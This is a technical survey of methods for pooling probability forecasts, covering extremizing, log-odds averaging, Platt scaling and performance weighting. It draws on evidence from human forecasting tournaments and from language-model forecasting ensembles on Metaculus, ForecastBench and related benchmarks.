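For untrained volunteers working alone, 30 days before a question resolved, taking the arithmetic mean of their forecasts reduced noise, which improved the expected Brier score by 0.07. It also increased bias and reduced information, which worsened the score by 0.02, for a net gain of 0.05. Averaging on the probit scale, which resembles log odds, improved the score entirely by reducing noise. It avoided nearly all of the 0.02 loss because it left the crowd's bias and information about the same as a typical member's.

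Rules that extremize did more. One of them, a Bayesian aggregator that needs no past outcomes, estimates how much of the disagreement among forecasters is noise and usually pushes the probit average away from 50%. About half of its gain came from reducing noise, and the rest came from reducing bias and extracting more information. Reducing bias mattered more on questions far from resolution, while extracting information mattered more on those close to it, when news has begun to reach some forecasters before others. Prediction markets extracted still more information, though the project ran them in a form comparable with the other groups only in its second year.

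The study also measured what each part of a method much like the project's own contributed. The method used weights for recency, weights for accuracy and effort, and a fitted slope and intercept. The slope and intercept accounted for essentially all of the reduction in bias and most of the added information, while each set of weights accounted for about half of the noise reduction. Extremizing and weighting therefore had largely different effects, although the slope and intercept alone scored about as well as the complete method.

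Some of the gain from extremizing had little to do with pooling. The researchers worded every question so that Yes meant a change from the status quo, and found that individual forecasts, like their average, were too close to 50%. Since most such changes don't happen, pushing low forecasts lower corrects for people expecting too much change. A crowd that started from good base rates would need less of this correction, and the researchers recommend supplying them before asking for forecasts.

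### Why teams and experts need less

The best factor varied between groups. Satopää and colleagues note in presenting their partial-information model that the average of a superforecaster team often needed little or no extremizing, and that groups with higher self-assessed expertise needed less than others. The natural explanation is that teammates share articles and arguments, which brings their ρ, and therefore the best d, close to 1.

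The decomposition study tested this more directly with crowds of ten that mixed team members and people who had worked alone. The Bayesian aggregator did better relative to simpler averages as the number of people who had worked alone increased. When nearly everyone came from the same team, it did worse than the plain probit average because it treated some of the team's remaining disagreement as private information when almost all of it was noise. For superforecasters, the differences between the rules that need no past outcomes were small and not statistically significant. Even rules fitted to past outcomes did no better than averaging the superforecasters' forecasts, except shortly before resolution.

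Exaggeration is a rival explanation, because a group whose reports are already too extreme also needs less extremizing. This is unlikely for superforecasters, whom Mellers and colleagues found to be better calibrated than trained volunteers in ordinary teams. It is harder to rule out for people who merely rate themselves as experts. They may share more evidence, or they may just be more confident, and either would lower the fitted extremizing factor.

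### Overfitting and other platforms

The main objection to extremizing is that d is a free parameter. Unless a forecasting record is perfectly calibrated, some factor other than 1 would have improved its score, but that factor may not help on the next question. Sevilla held this view before he tested Neyman and Roughgarden's factor on 899 resolved Metaculus questions. The table below compares extremizing with simpler choices, based on his full results. The scores are Brier scores, and the first column is for aggregates that give recent forecasts more weight.

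| Rule | Recency-weighted | Unweighted |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.122 | 0.138 |
| Median | 0.121 | 0.134 |
| Log-odds mean | 0.116 | 0.130 |
| Arithmetic mean, best factor in hindsight (1.60) | 0.112 | 0.127 |
| Log-odds mean, best factor in hindsight (1.55 and 1.50) | 0.111 | 0.126 |
| Log-odds mean, Neyman–Roughgarden factor, away from 50% | 0.111 | 0.126 |
| Log-odds mean, Neyman–Roughgarden factor, away from 36% | 0.106 | 0.120 |

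Extremizing the log-odds mean away from 50% gained 0.004 or 0.005. Weighting by recency gained 0.014, about three times as much, so when a pool contains stale forecasts, dealing with them is more urgent than tuning the extremizing factor.

The table also contains the best evidence against the charge of overfitting. Neyman and Roughgarden derived their factor from theory, without seeing these questions, and it did as well as the factor Sevilla chose knowing the answers. Their theorem doesn't strictly apply to log odds, so this is more a successful guess than a confirmed prediction, but nobody fitted their factor to Metaculus data. The tests on Good Judgment data are further evidence, since they scored each rule on questions left out of the fitting.

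Testing an extremizing factor on held-out questions guards against overfitting within a tournament, but the factor may still not suit a different crowd. The best factor for the arithmetic mean was about 3.4 on the Good Judgment questions and 1.60 on Metaculus. An average of 0.80 becomes 0.99 with the first factor (ignoring the fitted constant) and 0.90 with the second. If 0.90 is right, forecasting 0.99 worsens the expected Brier score by about 0.008 per question, which is most of the 0.010 improvement from extremizing the arithmetic mean on Metaculus. One likely reason the factors differ is that Metaculus users can often see the community's forecast before they give their own, so they have more information in common.

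A platform's calibration can also change over time. Some Metaculus users have argued against extremizing its community forecast because it was clearly underconfident before 2020 but much closer to calibrated in the years just after. A factor fitted to the early questions would have made the later forecasts too extreme. The decomposition study found a milder version of this problem in the Good Judgment data. The fitted slope and intercept seemed to add noise on distant questions, probably because they treated irrelevant variation as information. The study remedies this by shrinking the fitted values towards no adjustment, which is sensible whenever the record is short.

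Sevilla's recommendation was tentative, and the evidence supports about that level of confidence. For a large crowd of people who work mostly separately, multiplying the mean log-odds by a modest factor has helped more often than not. Powell and colleagues fitted factors of about 3.4 for the Good Judgment questions and 4 for the general-knowledge statements, but those were for arithmetic means and are probably too large for log-odds means.

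### What a fitted factor absorbs

The Good Judgment volunteers had little reason to misreport. Mellers and colleagues paid $150 in the first year and $250 in the second to everyone who answered enough questions, regardless of accuracy. Public leaderboards did list the top 10% in each group by Brier score, so someone who cared only about the status of appearing there might have gambled on extreme forecasts.

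The scoring may have given forecasters more reason to distort their confidence than the pay did. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) proves that a Brier score weighted by participation rate can reward forecasts more extreme than the forecaster believes. It considers whether the project gained 10% to 20% over its rivals by exploiting an improper score, and concludes that it would have won anyway, since its superforecasters were reportedly 35% to 72% more accurate than any other team. Forecasters can also distort by withholding evidence, but the decomposition study found little sign of this among superforecasters, whose remaining disagreements looked like noise.

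Even so, a fitted factor can't show whether a crowd was honest. Suppose honest reports would need a factor d₀, and every member reports with the slope b. The mean of the reported log odds is then b times the mean of the believed ones, and the factor that fits the record is

d = d₀ / b.

A fitted factor of 1.5 could come from an honest crowd that needs 1.5, a crowd that hedges with b = 0.75 and would otherwise need only 1.13, or a crowd that exaggerates with b = 1.2 and would otherwise need 1.8. The 2014 logit model has the same ambiguity, because its constant measures how far the experts' log odds fall short of the right ones, whatever the cause.

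The ambiguity is harmless when pooling next month's forecasts from the same people under the same rules, because the factor corrects for both missing information and hedging. It becomes a problem when b changes, for example because a platform introduces a prize for first place. If b rises from 1 to 2, the correct factor falls from 1.5 to 0.75, and a pool that still uses 1.5 will amplify the exaggeration. The skew adjustment has a similar weakness, since a few members who exaggerate in the same direction stretch the tail of the distribution just as an informed minority does. The tournaments randomized training and teamwork but not the reward for accuracy, so they provide no estimate of how much b changes with incentives.

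## Extremizing and recalibrating language-model ensembles

Repeated runs of one language model share most of their information, so their average should need only slight extremizing. *AIA Forecaster*, Bridgewater AIA Labs' November 2025 report on its system, found that strong extremizing worked better.

The system runs OpenAI's o3 ten separate times on each question. Each run chooses its own searches, searches again if necessary and ends with a probability. A supervisor model then reads the reasoning from all ten runs and searches further to settle any disagreements. It produces a revised forecast and rates its confidence that the revision goes in the right direction. If the rating is high, the system uses the revised forecast. Otherwise, it uses the mean of the ten forecasts. Finally, the system applies Platt scaling with a fixed slope of √3.

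The researchers tested these steps on 498 ForecastBench questions:

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| One run, picked at random | 0.1182 |
| Arithmetic mean of ten runs | 0.1140 |
| Median of ten runs | 0.1138 |
| Mean with the supervisor's revisions | 0.1125 |
| Log-odds mean, multiplied by √3 | 0.1085 |
| Arithmetic mean, Platt scaling with slope √3 | 0.1076 |
| Arithmetic mean, Platt scaling fitted on the same benchmark | 0.1071 |
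| Arithmetic mean, Platt scaling fitted on other questions | 0.1104 |

Multiplying the mean's log odds by a constant improved the score by 0.0064, more than the 0.0042 gained by averaging ten runs instead of using one. The largest gains came from forecasts between 60% and 80%. A constant of √3 raises a 70% forecast to 81%, which improves the score if events forecast at 70% happen more than about 76% of the time.

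The supervisor's value is less clear. It improved the uncorrected mean by 0.0015, but the complete system scored 0.1076, the same as the scaled mean without a supervisor. On a harder set of 1,610 prediction-market questions, the system scored 0.1258 with the supervisor and 0.1242 without it. Halawi and colleagues proposed an older method in 2024, in which a model reads the forecasts and writes a final one without searching again. That method scored 0.1168, worse than the plain mean, because the model gave too much weight to outlying runs.

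Fitting the slope to outcomes added little. A slope fitted on the same benchmark, with each question excluded from the fit used to score it, beat a slope of √3 by only 0.0005. One fitted on Halawi and colleagues' older questions kept a little over half of the gain. Isotonic regression, which can fit any rising curve, scored 0.1097 when fitted on the benchmark and 0.1134 when fitted on the older questions, barely better than no correction.

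In hindsight, the best slope for the system was 2.27. Missing information alone is unlikely to explain a slope that large. If the noise in ten runs has a correlation of 0.8, the symmetric model from earlier gives d = 1.22. The rest would have to come from hedging, with a reporting slope of b = 1.22/2.27 = 0.54. A member with that slope reports 0.72 when its information supports 0.85. The researchers also attribute the slope to hedging, but their example of a member reporting 0.60 when the true probability is 0.85 implies b = 0.23, a much stronger distortion than the fit supports.

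The superforecasters' median on the same questions had a best slope of 1.72. About eight superforecasters answered each question, and the same model gives a slope of 1.72 for eight honest forecasters when ρ is 0.52. Differences in information could therefore explain the superforecasters' slope without any hedging.

### Platt scaling and log-odds extremizing

The two corrections in the table are the same operation applied to different averages. With slope d and intercept c, Platt scaling turns a forecast p into a forecast q by

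ln(q/(1 − q)) = c + d × ln(p/(1 − p)).

If p is the log-odds mean, then ln(p/(1 − p)) is by definition the average of the members' log odds. Setting c = 0 leaves d times that average, which is log-odds extremizing. In probabilities, this is q = p^d/(p^d + (1 − p)^d), the function that Baron and colleagues used for human forecasts.

The Bridgewater researchers chose Platt scaling because it needs only one forecast as input, so it can correct the supervisor's revision. Log-odds extremizing works on the ten original reports. They also got a slightly better score from scaling the arithmetic mean than from scaling the log-odds mean. This is a little surprising, since the log-odds mean is usually further from 50% and the best slope in hindsight was above √3. One possible reason is that a single run at 0.99 moves the log-odds mean much more than the arithmetic mean. But the difference was only 0.0009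 on 498 questions and may be noise.

The intercept matters when the base rate is far from 50%. Extremizing away from a base rate with log odds ℓ₀ is equivalent to Platt scaling with slope d and intercept c = (1 − d)ℓ₀. With a base rate of 33% and d = √3, c is 0.52. A pooled forecast of 0.40 then becomes 0.45, while the same slope without an intercept gives 0.33. An intercept fitted to past outcomes can account for the base rate, but the AIA system's fixed correction has no intercept.

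### Correcting the humans too

In the headline comparison, the AIA system scored better than the superforecasters' median only after its correction. The median scored 0.1110, while the system scored 0.1125 with the supervisor's revisions but before the correction, and 0.1076 after it. However, a slope can also improve human forecasts, so comparing corrected machines with uncorrected people is unfair.

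The Bridgewater researchers recognized this and applied a range of slopes to both. With its slope of √3, the system still beat the superforecasters at their own best slope of 1.72. But its lead must be smaller than the original 0.0034, and even the original lead was not statistically significant (p = 0.15). Metaculus raises the same objection to an earlier claim by Phan and colleagues. On 177 Metaculus questions, Platt scaling improved their system's score from 0.0999 to 0.0934, ahead of the human crowd's 0.0952, but nobody had scaled the crowd's forecasts.

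A second problem is that both tests used questions that had already resolved, so searches could reveal information from after the forecast date. The searches are supposed to exclude such material, but web pages change. When the Bridgewater team asked about a chess player's ranking with a cutoff of July 2024, the search tool returned text that mentioned a 2025 tournament. The team estimates that 1.65% of search results leaked later information. Excluding every question that a checking model flagged changed the Brier score only from 0.1159 to 0.1161, which suggests that the leaks had little effect. This is not conclusive, because the checking model missed 9 of the 25 leaks in a sample that the researchers reviewed by hand.

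Leaks could distort a fitted slope even more than they distort the ranking. A run that finds a hint of the answer and raises its forecast only partway will be right more often than its stated probability implies. It will look underconfident, and a slope fitted to such runs will be too steep for questions about the future. The researchers did run a live test on 64 prediction markets in August 2025, where the system scored 0.1002 and the market prices 0.1111. The sample was too small to show whether the difference was real, and the test didn't compare corrected and uncorrected forecasts.

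### Recalibration and caps in the Metaculus tournaments

Bots in live tournaments cannot look up the answers, so their forecasts are better suited to recalibration. Metaculus fitted Platt scaling to bots' forecasts from the first two quarters of 2025. Wilson and Bash report that the first quarter alone had 34 bot makers and 424 questions. Recalibration improved the Brier score on average by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions (p = 0.0005) and 0.005 on multiple-choice questions.

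A gain of 0.016 is large. If the recalibrated forecasts are themselves calibrated, the gain equals the average squared distance between the old and new forecasts, so the typical change was about 13 percentage points. But either a slope above 1, which corrects cautious bots, or a slope below 1, which corrects overconfident ones, could improve the score this much, and Metaculus' summary doesn't report the slope. Some of the gain may also have come from the intercept. A bot whose forecasts average 40% when 33% of events happen can gain about 0.005 by lowering them all.

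The bots also may not all have needed the same correction. In the last quarter of 2024, Metaculus found that the top bot and the Pros were already well calibrated. The Pros won because they were better at distinguishing events that would happen from those that wouldn't, and adjusting the slope of a bot's forecasts can't improve that ability.

Metaculus' *FutureEval forecasting bot maker survey*, from autumn 2025, covered 39 developers, 29 of whom had won prizes. Among the winners, capping forecasts at a fixed minimum and maximum was correlated with higher scores (r = 0.48, p = 0.005), which may be a reason to avoid extreme forecasts. Seven of the top 15 winning bots (47%) used caps, compared with four of the bottom 14 (29%).

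Metaculus' likely explanation is that one confident mistake, such as misreading the question or relying on stale news, can erase a season's gains. Tournament scores are logarithmic, so raising a forecast from 0.95 to 0.99 gains about 4 points if the event happens and loses about 161 if it doesn't. The change is worthwhile only if the event is more than 97.5% likely, and few bots interpret questions reliably enough to justify that confidence.

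Capping and extremizing can both help because they affect different forecasts. A slope of √3 followed by a cap of 0.95 turns 0.60 into 0.67 and 0.70 into 0.81, the range where the AIA system gained most. It turns 0.97 into 0.95, whereas the slope alone would produce 0.998. A bot's forecasts can overstate ordinary uncertainty and still allow too little for the chance that the bot misunderstood the question. If the slopes Metaculus fitted were below 1, the two adjustments don't conflict, since both would reduce overconfidence.

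The link between caps and success has not held up so far. In Metaculus' survey after the spring 2026 tournament, *What AI forecasting strategy works best?*, capping had no relationship with score (r = −0.03, 41 bots). The sample included bots that won nothing, so this isn't an exact replication. Bots that extremized tended to score lower (r = −0.30, p = 0.055), but Metaculus tested 33 features, so a correlation this strong could easily appear by chance.

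Developers' accounts are mixed too. In Metaculus' *Strategy advice from AI forecasting bot makers*, one developer reports dropping fixed extremizing and hedging halfway through the season because both seemed to do more harm than good, and another found extremizing unhelpful and rolled it back. A third placed 20th in the autumn with a simple bot, added extremizing along with several other features, and fell to about 63rd. A fourth reports that calibration worked. Few of them tested one change at a time, so their accounts are better evidence of how easily a correction goes wrong than of the right value of d.

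### Calibration in newer systems

Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, tested several corrections on the Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster. As the model searches, it updates a record of its probability, the evidence for and against, and the open questions. The system makes five runs per question, each limited to forecasts between 2% and 98%. The main test used Gemini 3.1 Pro on 400 ForecastBench questions, some of them the same question on two dates.

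The log-odds mean did slightly better than the arithmetic mean, perhaps partly because failed runs affect it less. A failed run returns 0.50, which has log odds of zero. If the other four runs report 0.95, the failure lowers the arithmetic mean to 0.86 but the log-odds mean only to 0.91.

Murphy then allowed the system to pull the pooled forecast towards 50% when the runs disagreed, with a factor d of at most 1. The best value in cross-validation was d = 1, which means no pull. Platt scaling, which allows a factor above 1, also brought no statistically clear improvement. It failed to do so despite a slight advantage in the test, where the fitting data could include forecasts of the same question for other dates. On this evidence, a pool of Gemini 3.1 Pro runs needs little correction towards or away from 50%.

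Another model, Kimi K2.5, did benefit in preliminary tests. Murphy measured accuracy with the Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so higher is better. Platt scaling added 1.48 points when the model had no market price and 0.72 when it did. Near an index of 70, these gains lower the Brier score by about 0.009 and 0.004. A good market price already provides much of the improvement that recalibration would add.

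An overall slope near 1 can also hide opposite errors. Murphy found forecasts overconfident on questions from Polymarket, a prediction market, and underconfident on those from DBnomics, a database of economic statistics. (In the main test, a simple statistical model made the DBnomics forecasts, not the language model.) Murphy therefore also tried a version of Platt scaling with a shared slope and a separate intercept for each source, which raised the gains on Kimi K2.5 to 1.80 and 0.98 points. Separate intercepts can correct a bias towards Yes or No, but correcting overconfidence on one source and underconfidence on another would require separate slopes.

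Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LEAP*, found a clear case of overconfidence. In their baseline, a model reads all the evidence in one prompt and writes a forecast. Its stated confidence was too high by an average of 0.317 on their measure. Their own method, LEAP, cut this to 0.150. It asks the model to judge each piece of evidence separately, without seeing the rest, and a formula then combines the judgments with a prior probability. For a yes-or-no question, the formula amounts to

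log odds = prior log odds + η × (sum of the evidence's log likelihood ratios),

where each ratio compares how likely the evidence is if the answer is yes and if it is no. The factor η works like an extremizing factor that pushes away from the base rate. In this table, "calibration error" is the average gap between the model's confidence in its top answer and how often that answer was right.

| Version | Brier score | Calibration error |
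|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | 0.269 | 0.184 |
| Single prompt with LEAP's prior | 0.251 | 0.151 |
| Mean of two such runs | 0.250 | 0.147 |
| LEAP without the prior | 0.281 | 0.213 |
| LEAP without grouping evidence from the same source | 0.230 | 0.158 |
| LEAP without repeated checks of each judgment | 0.222 | 0.122 |
| LEAP, η = 0.5 | 0.217 | 0.101 |
| LEAP, η = 1 | 0.206 | 0.088 |
| LEAP, η = 2 | 0.214 | 0.109 |

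Averaging a second run barely reduced the calibration error, as expected if both runs are overconfident in the same way. Leaving out the prior hurt performance the most. Without grouping, several pages that repeat one report count as separate evidence, which makes the forecast too extreme. In the formula for d, ρ represents this problem. Once LEAP accounts for the repetition, neither doubling nor halving the weight of the evidence helps, though the meaning of η = 1 depends on how the developers converted verbal judgments into numbers.

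LEAP's questions include multiple-choice and information-seeking tasks, so its Brier scores are not comparable with ForecastBench's. LEAP improved the Brier score for three of five models and left the other two about the same or slightly worse. Murphy tried a related method on 80 questions, asking a model how typical each search result would be under each outcome. This method scored 65.7 on the Brier Index, compared with 70.4 for the system's ordinary forecasts. It worked best when Murphy multiplied the summed evidence by 0.35, a value chosen using the same questions. For ten pieces of evidence, the symmetric model gives that multiplier when ρ is about 0.2, so even modest repetition calls for a heavy discount.

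### When d should exceed 1

These results look contradictory only if all language models are supposed to need the same correction. Since d = d₀/b, where d₀ is the factor for honest members, d exceeds 1 only when b is smaller than d₀. For ten members, the symmetric model gives:

| Correlation of members' noise | Hedging, b = 0.5 | Honest, b = 1 | Exaggerating, b = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ρ = 0.5 | 3.64 | 1.82 | 1.21 |
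| ρ = 0.8 | 2.44 | 1.22 | 0.81 |
| ρ = 0.95 | 2.09 | 1.05 | 0.70 |

Repeated runs of one model probably have a ρ near the bottom of the table, so whether extremizing helps depends almost entirely on whether the model is cautious. At ρ = 0.95, a reporting slope b of just 1.05 removes the case for extremizing. Different models with different search tools can be more overconfident before extremizing stops helping, if their noise is less correlated. At ρ = 0.5, extremizing still helps unless b exceeds 1.82. A developer who replaces ten runs of one model with ten different models may therefore need a larger d, even if each model is somewhat overconfident.

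When each run does its own search, the runs can find different articles, which lowers ρ and raises d₀. When all of them read the same summary or see the same market price, each adds less information to the others. Without search, a model may also be confident about facts that have changed since its training. In the live test in *AIA Forecaster*, the system's Brier score without search was 0.361 on the 64 markets, while answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. Forecasts that bad need a d well below 1, and a fixed slope of √3 makes them worse.

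When there is no record to fit, d = √3 is a reasonable starting point for a cautious model that searches. An untested model is safer with d = 1, because √3 slightly hurt the ensemble in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*. The choice also needs checking whenever the model changes. One developer told Metaculus that they switched to Claude Opus 4.6 halfway through the spring tournament and found it overconfident. A slope fitted to a more cautious predecessor would have made that overconfidence worse.

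## Weighting members by past performance

Weights set how much each member contributes to a pooled forecast, whereas a slope changes only how confident the forecast is. Weights can help when some members are more accurate than others, or when several members make the same mistakes, which an equal average counts several times. *Performance weighting* sets the weights from a record of past forecasts and outcomes.

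### Four ways to set the weights

The simplest scheme uses each member's own score. If Bᵢ is member i's average Brier score on past questions, one choice is

wᵢ = (1/Bᵢ) / Σⱼ(1/Bⱼ),

which gives a member that scores 0.10 twice the weight of one that scores 0.20. A more drastic version keeps only the few members with the best scores and averages them equally.

Such scores are comparable only if the members answered similar questions at similar times. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, studied two seasons of a US government tournament in which people chose what to forecast and when. Accuracy rose steadily as the resolution date approached, so people who forecast late looked more skilled than they were. The researchers estimated skill better by accounting for timing and by using item response models. These models, which come from educational testing,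 estimate how hard each question is and how well it separates strong forecasters from weak ones. The scores of a bot that joins a tournament halfway through need the same adjustments.

David Budescu and Eva Chen instead measure what each member adds to the crowd. For every past question, they score the crowd's average with member i and again without it:

Cᵢ = average of (crowd's Brier score without i − crowd's Brier score with i).

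Members with a positive Cᵢ get weights in proportion to it, and the rest get zero. This can differ a lot from weighting by accuracy. Suppose three members report 0.60, 0.70 and 0.90 on questions where the event happens 75% of the time. The member at 0.70 is the most accurate, but its contribution is slightly negative because the other two average exactly 0.75. The member at 0.90 is 15 points too high but gets most of the weight because it offsets the others' low forecasts. Contribution weights can therefore reward exaggerated forecasts when the other members' forecasts are too cautious, and developers might exploit this.

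Roger Cooke's *classical model* suits experts who have no forecasting record. They first answer test questions about quantities the analyst already knows, giving a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for each. If an expert is calibrated, the true values should fall into the four resulting ranges 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. With n questions, expected shares pⱼ and observed shares sⱼ, the calibration score is

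P(χ²₃ ≥ 2n Σ sⱼ ln(sⱼ/pⱼ)),

roughly the probability that a calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. An information score measures how narrow the expert's ranges are. The weight is proportional to calibration times information, and it is zero if calibration falls below a cutoff. For yes-or-no forecasts, the analyst can compare stated probabilities with observed frequencies instead.

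Cooke's scheme penalizes overconfidence heavily. If an expert's 90% ranges miss the true value on six of 20 questions, three on each side, and the other 14 values split evenly around the expert's median, the calibration score is 0.10, compared with 1 for an expert who misses once on each side. With the same miss rate over 100 questions, the score would be about one in a million. Narrow ranges raise the information score, but by far too little to offset the lower calibration score.

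Regression chooses all the weights together. It looks for the wᵢ that minimize the past Brier score of Σwᵢpᵢ, and so takes account of members that duplicate each other. The analyst can require the weights to be positive and sum to 1, which makes the result a weighted average, or drop either condition. Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, give the solution for two forecasts whose weights sum to 1. Let g be the forecast already in use, f the new one, d = f − g their disagreement and e = g − y the error of the old forecast. (Here d is not the extremizing factor.) The best weight on f, and the resulting improvement in the Brier score, are

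λ = −E[de]/E[d²] and E[de]²/E[d²].

The best weight for a new member is positive if the old forecast tends to be too low when the new member's is higher and too high when it is lower. This can be true even if the new member is less accurate overall. If the new member tends to disagree in the wrong direction, the best weight is negative, and the pool moves away from its forecast.

### What weighting has done for human forecasts

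Selecting people by their records has worked well in large tournaments. In Powell and colleagues' comparison, the mean of the five forecasters with the best records beat both the arithmetic mean and the log-odds mean of the whole crowd. Budescu and Chen tested contribution weights on 1,233 people forecasting almost 200 current events. These weights beat both equal weights and weights based on each person's own accuracy.

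Weighting members by past performance helps less when other adjustments already provide part of the improvement. For example, with its fitted slope and intercept, the Good Judgment Project's method scored about as well without weights as with them.

In one large comparison of Cooke's scheme with equal weighting, Abigail Colson and Cooke reviewed 33 professional studies from 2006 to 2015. Performance weights beat equal weights in 32 of them when the researchers used the same test questions to set and judge the weights, and in 26 when they set the weights on 80% of the questions and judged them on the rest. Twenty-six is still far more than chance would give, but the researchers scored both methods by the scheme's own measure, the product of calibration and information, and a Brier score might have ranked them differently.

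All of these schemes need a track record, which new forecasters don't have. Himmelstein and colleagues found that psychological tests taken beforehand, particularly of intelligence, helped predict accuracy early in a season. As results came in, past performance became the better predictor.

### Why equal weights are hard to beat

A plain average of forecasts often beats one with carefully estimated weights. Economists call this the forecast combination puzzle. It happens for two reasons, both of which follow from the arithmetic of squared error.

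Moderately wrong weights do little harm. In the two-forecast case, a weight that is off by δ adds E[d²]δ² to the expected loss, so an error of 0.1 adds a quarter as much as an error of 0.2. The market-price experiment in *AIA Forecaster* shows how little the score can change near the best weights. On 1,610 prediction-market questions, the system scored 0.126 and the market price 0.111. *AIA Forecaster* fitted positive weights that sum to 1 and got 0.33 for the system and 0.67 for the price. This pool scored 0.106, better than either alone. Each question was scored using weights fitted without it.

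Those numbers and the formula imply that the two forecasts typically differed by about 21 percentage points, and that equal weights would have scored about 0.107. Equal weights, which require no fitting, would therefore have achieved nearly three quarters of the gain over the market price. The right weight was also uncertain. The 95% interval for the system's share ran from 0.12 to 0.47, and even that may be too narrow because the questions came from only 322 markets, each sampled on five dates.

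The other reason is that estimated weights pick up noise. Fitting k weights that sum to 1 on n independent questions raises the expected Brier score on new questions by roughly

(k − 1)/n × the pool's Brier score.

For ten members and a pool that scores 0.10, errors in the fitted weights worsen the score by 0.018 with 50 past questions and by 0.003 with 300. If the ideal weights would improve on equal weights by 0.003, fitted weights need about 300 past questions just to match equal weights. Few AI models stay in use long enough to answer that many questions in one tournament, and several questions about the same election provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated questions.

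The Bridgewater team had the same problem on a smaller set of 76 ForecastBench questions from prediction markets. Their regression gave their system a weight of 0.87, with an interval from 0.42 to 1.00. On held-out questions, the weighted pool of the system and the market price scored 0.079, worse than the system's own 0.075. The price probably added little because the system already had it as an input. Without the price, the system scored 0.085.

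A compromise is to move from equal weights towards the fitted ones as the record grows:

wᵢ = (1 − α)/k + α × (fitted weight), where α = n/(n + τ).

Tiwari and colleagues use this kind of shrinkage with τ = 50, but they shrink each question source's weights towards weights fitted on all sources rather than towards equal weights. When a source has 50 resolved questions, its own weights count for half. A pool with many members has more weights to estimate, so it probably needs a larger τ.

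Their experiment is the best evidence that fitted weights can improve accuracy when the record is long. It combined existing forecasts from a market, a crowd or a statistical model on 4,974 resolved questions with forecasts from four open-weight language models that worked without search. It fitted the weights for each question only on questions that had resolved earlier. The best model alone scored 0.0946, much worse than the recalibrated existing forecasts at 0.0757 (lower is better). The weighted pool scored 0.0732, an improvement of 3.35% over the recalibrated forecasts, with an interval from 1.8% to 4.9%. More flexible methods, including one based on decision trees, were not measurably better.

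The models' average share of the weight fell from 0.20 in markets and crowds with the fewest participants to 0.03 in those with the most. Allowing negative weights also improved the score, which was 0.0739 when weights had to be positive. On a later set of 1,173 questions, the gain was about the same size, but its interval included zero.

### Two weaker models against a stronger one

Peng and colleagues asked whether two models can match a better one without access to its forecasts. They sorted 70 AI forecasters from ForecastBench into 16 overlapping groups, each with at least 1,000 questions that every member had answered. They fitted the weights on a random half of the questions and tested them on the other half. In each group, the target was the model that scored best on the test half, and they tried every pair of the other models, 1,121 pairs in all.

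Learned linear pooling computes its forecast as w₁p₁ + w₂p₂, capped at 1. Learned log-odds pooling takes a weighted sum of the log odds instead. The weights can't be negative, but they don't have to sum to 1.

| Rule | Groups where some pair matched or beat the best single model | Pairs that did so | Pairs that matched or beat both their members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned linear pooling | 11 of 16 | 28.1% | 95.7% |
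| Learned log-odds pooling | 8 of 16 | 7.5% | 91.2% |
| Arithmetic mean | 8 of 16 | 6.2% | 65.7% |
| Log-odds mean | 8 of 16 | 4.6% | 61.5% |

Larger pools added little. With learned linear pooling, some trio succeeded in 12 groups, and sets of four or five in 11.

Much of the advantage of learned linear pooling may come from rescaling rather than weighting. When weights don't sum to 1, they change the pool's confidence as well as the members' shares. In log-odds pooling, the sum of the weights is an extremizing factor, because w₁ℓ₁ + w₂ℓ₂ equals (w₁ + w₂) times a weighted mean. For the best pair in each group, this factor ranges from 0.76 to 1.58, with a median of about 1.01, so the models as a whole needed neither extremizing nor its opposite.

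In linear pooling, weights that sum to less than 1 pull every forecast towards 0. In the best pair from one group, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a weight of 0.45 and Mistral Large 0.23. If both forecasts are 0.90, the pooled forecast is 0.61, and if both are 0.20, it is 0.14. This is a good correction for models whose probabilities are generally too high. Log-odds pooling without a constant can't make this correction because it only moves forecasts towards or away from 50%. In that group, linear pooling let 27 of 28 pairs beat the best single model, while log-odds pooling let only two do so. Since the members were the same, the difference must come from the form of the pooling rule.

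The best pair's linear weights add up to between 0.66 and 0.79 in the five groups with the clearest gains, and to between 0.99 and 1.06 in the seven groups with the newest models. No group is in both sets. Older models seem to have leaned towards Yes, and weighting a pair helps less once that bias is gone.

Rescaling probably doesn't fully explain the pairs' performance. Peng and colleagues also recalibrated each weaker model on its own, with a slope and an intercept. The best of these matched the strongest model in seven groups, but matched the best pair in only two. The test favors the pairs, though, because a group of 18 has 136 pairs to choose from and only 17 weaker models. Peng and colleagues also didn't recalibrate the strongest model, so the results don't show whether a pair would beat it if they had.

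A more practical objection to the figure of 11 groups is that the researchers used the test results to identify both the strongest model and the winning pair, and a user choosing models today doesn't have those results. The 28.1% is more useful to that user because it is the success rate for a pair drawn at random from the list. The questions were also split at random, so training and test questions came from the same period, and parts of one compound question could land in both halves. Weights fitted to past questions may therefore do worse on future ones than these weights did in the test.

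### Fifteen models that were worse than a coin flip

Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, went further and gave every model its own coefficient, positive or negative. He had 15 models, from small local ones to Claude Opus 4.6, answer questions from the prediction market Manifold without access to search. He fitted the aggregators on 160 questions that resolved before September 2025 and tested them on 94 that resolved later, after every model's training cutoff.

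| Rule | Brier score on the 94 questions |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.241 |
| Always 50% | 0.250 |
| Neural network | 0.264 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.313 |
| Median | 0.343 |

The log-odds mean did worse than the median, which is no surprise when models without current news are often confidently wrong.

Logistic regression improved on the arithmetic mean by 0.072, but answering 50% to every question would have improved on it by 0.063. Most of the benefit therefore came from discounting the models' confidence. The regression added only 0.009 beyond that, and it beat the mean on only 46 of the 94 questions. It did rank likely events above unlikely ones somewhat better than chance, which the arithmetic mean did not.

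Douven's explanation is that the regression exploits differences between the models' errors. The size of a model's weight had a rank correlation of 0.48 with the independence of its errors and −0.08 with its accuracy, and nine of the 15 weights were negative. A negative weight can help when two models share an error, because subtracting one model's forecast from the other's removes that error. But with only 15 models, a correlation of 0.48 falls just short of the usual threshold for significance. Individual weights are also unstable when 15 of them are estimated from 160 questions.

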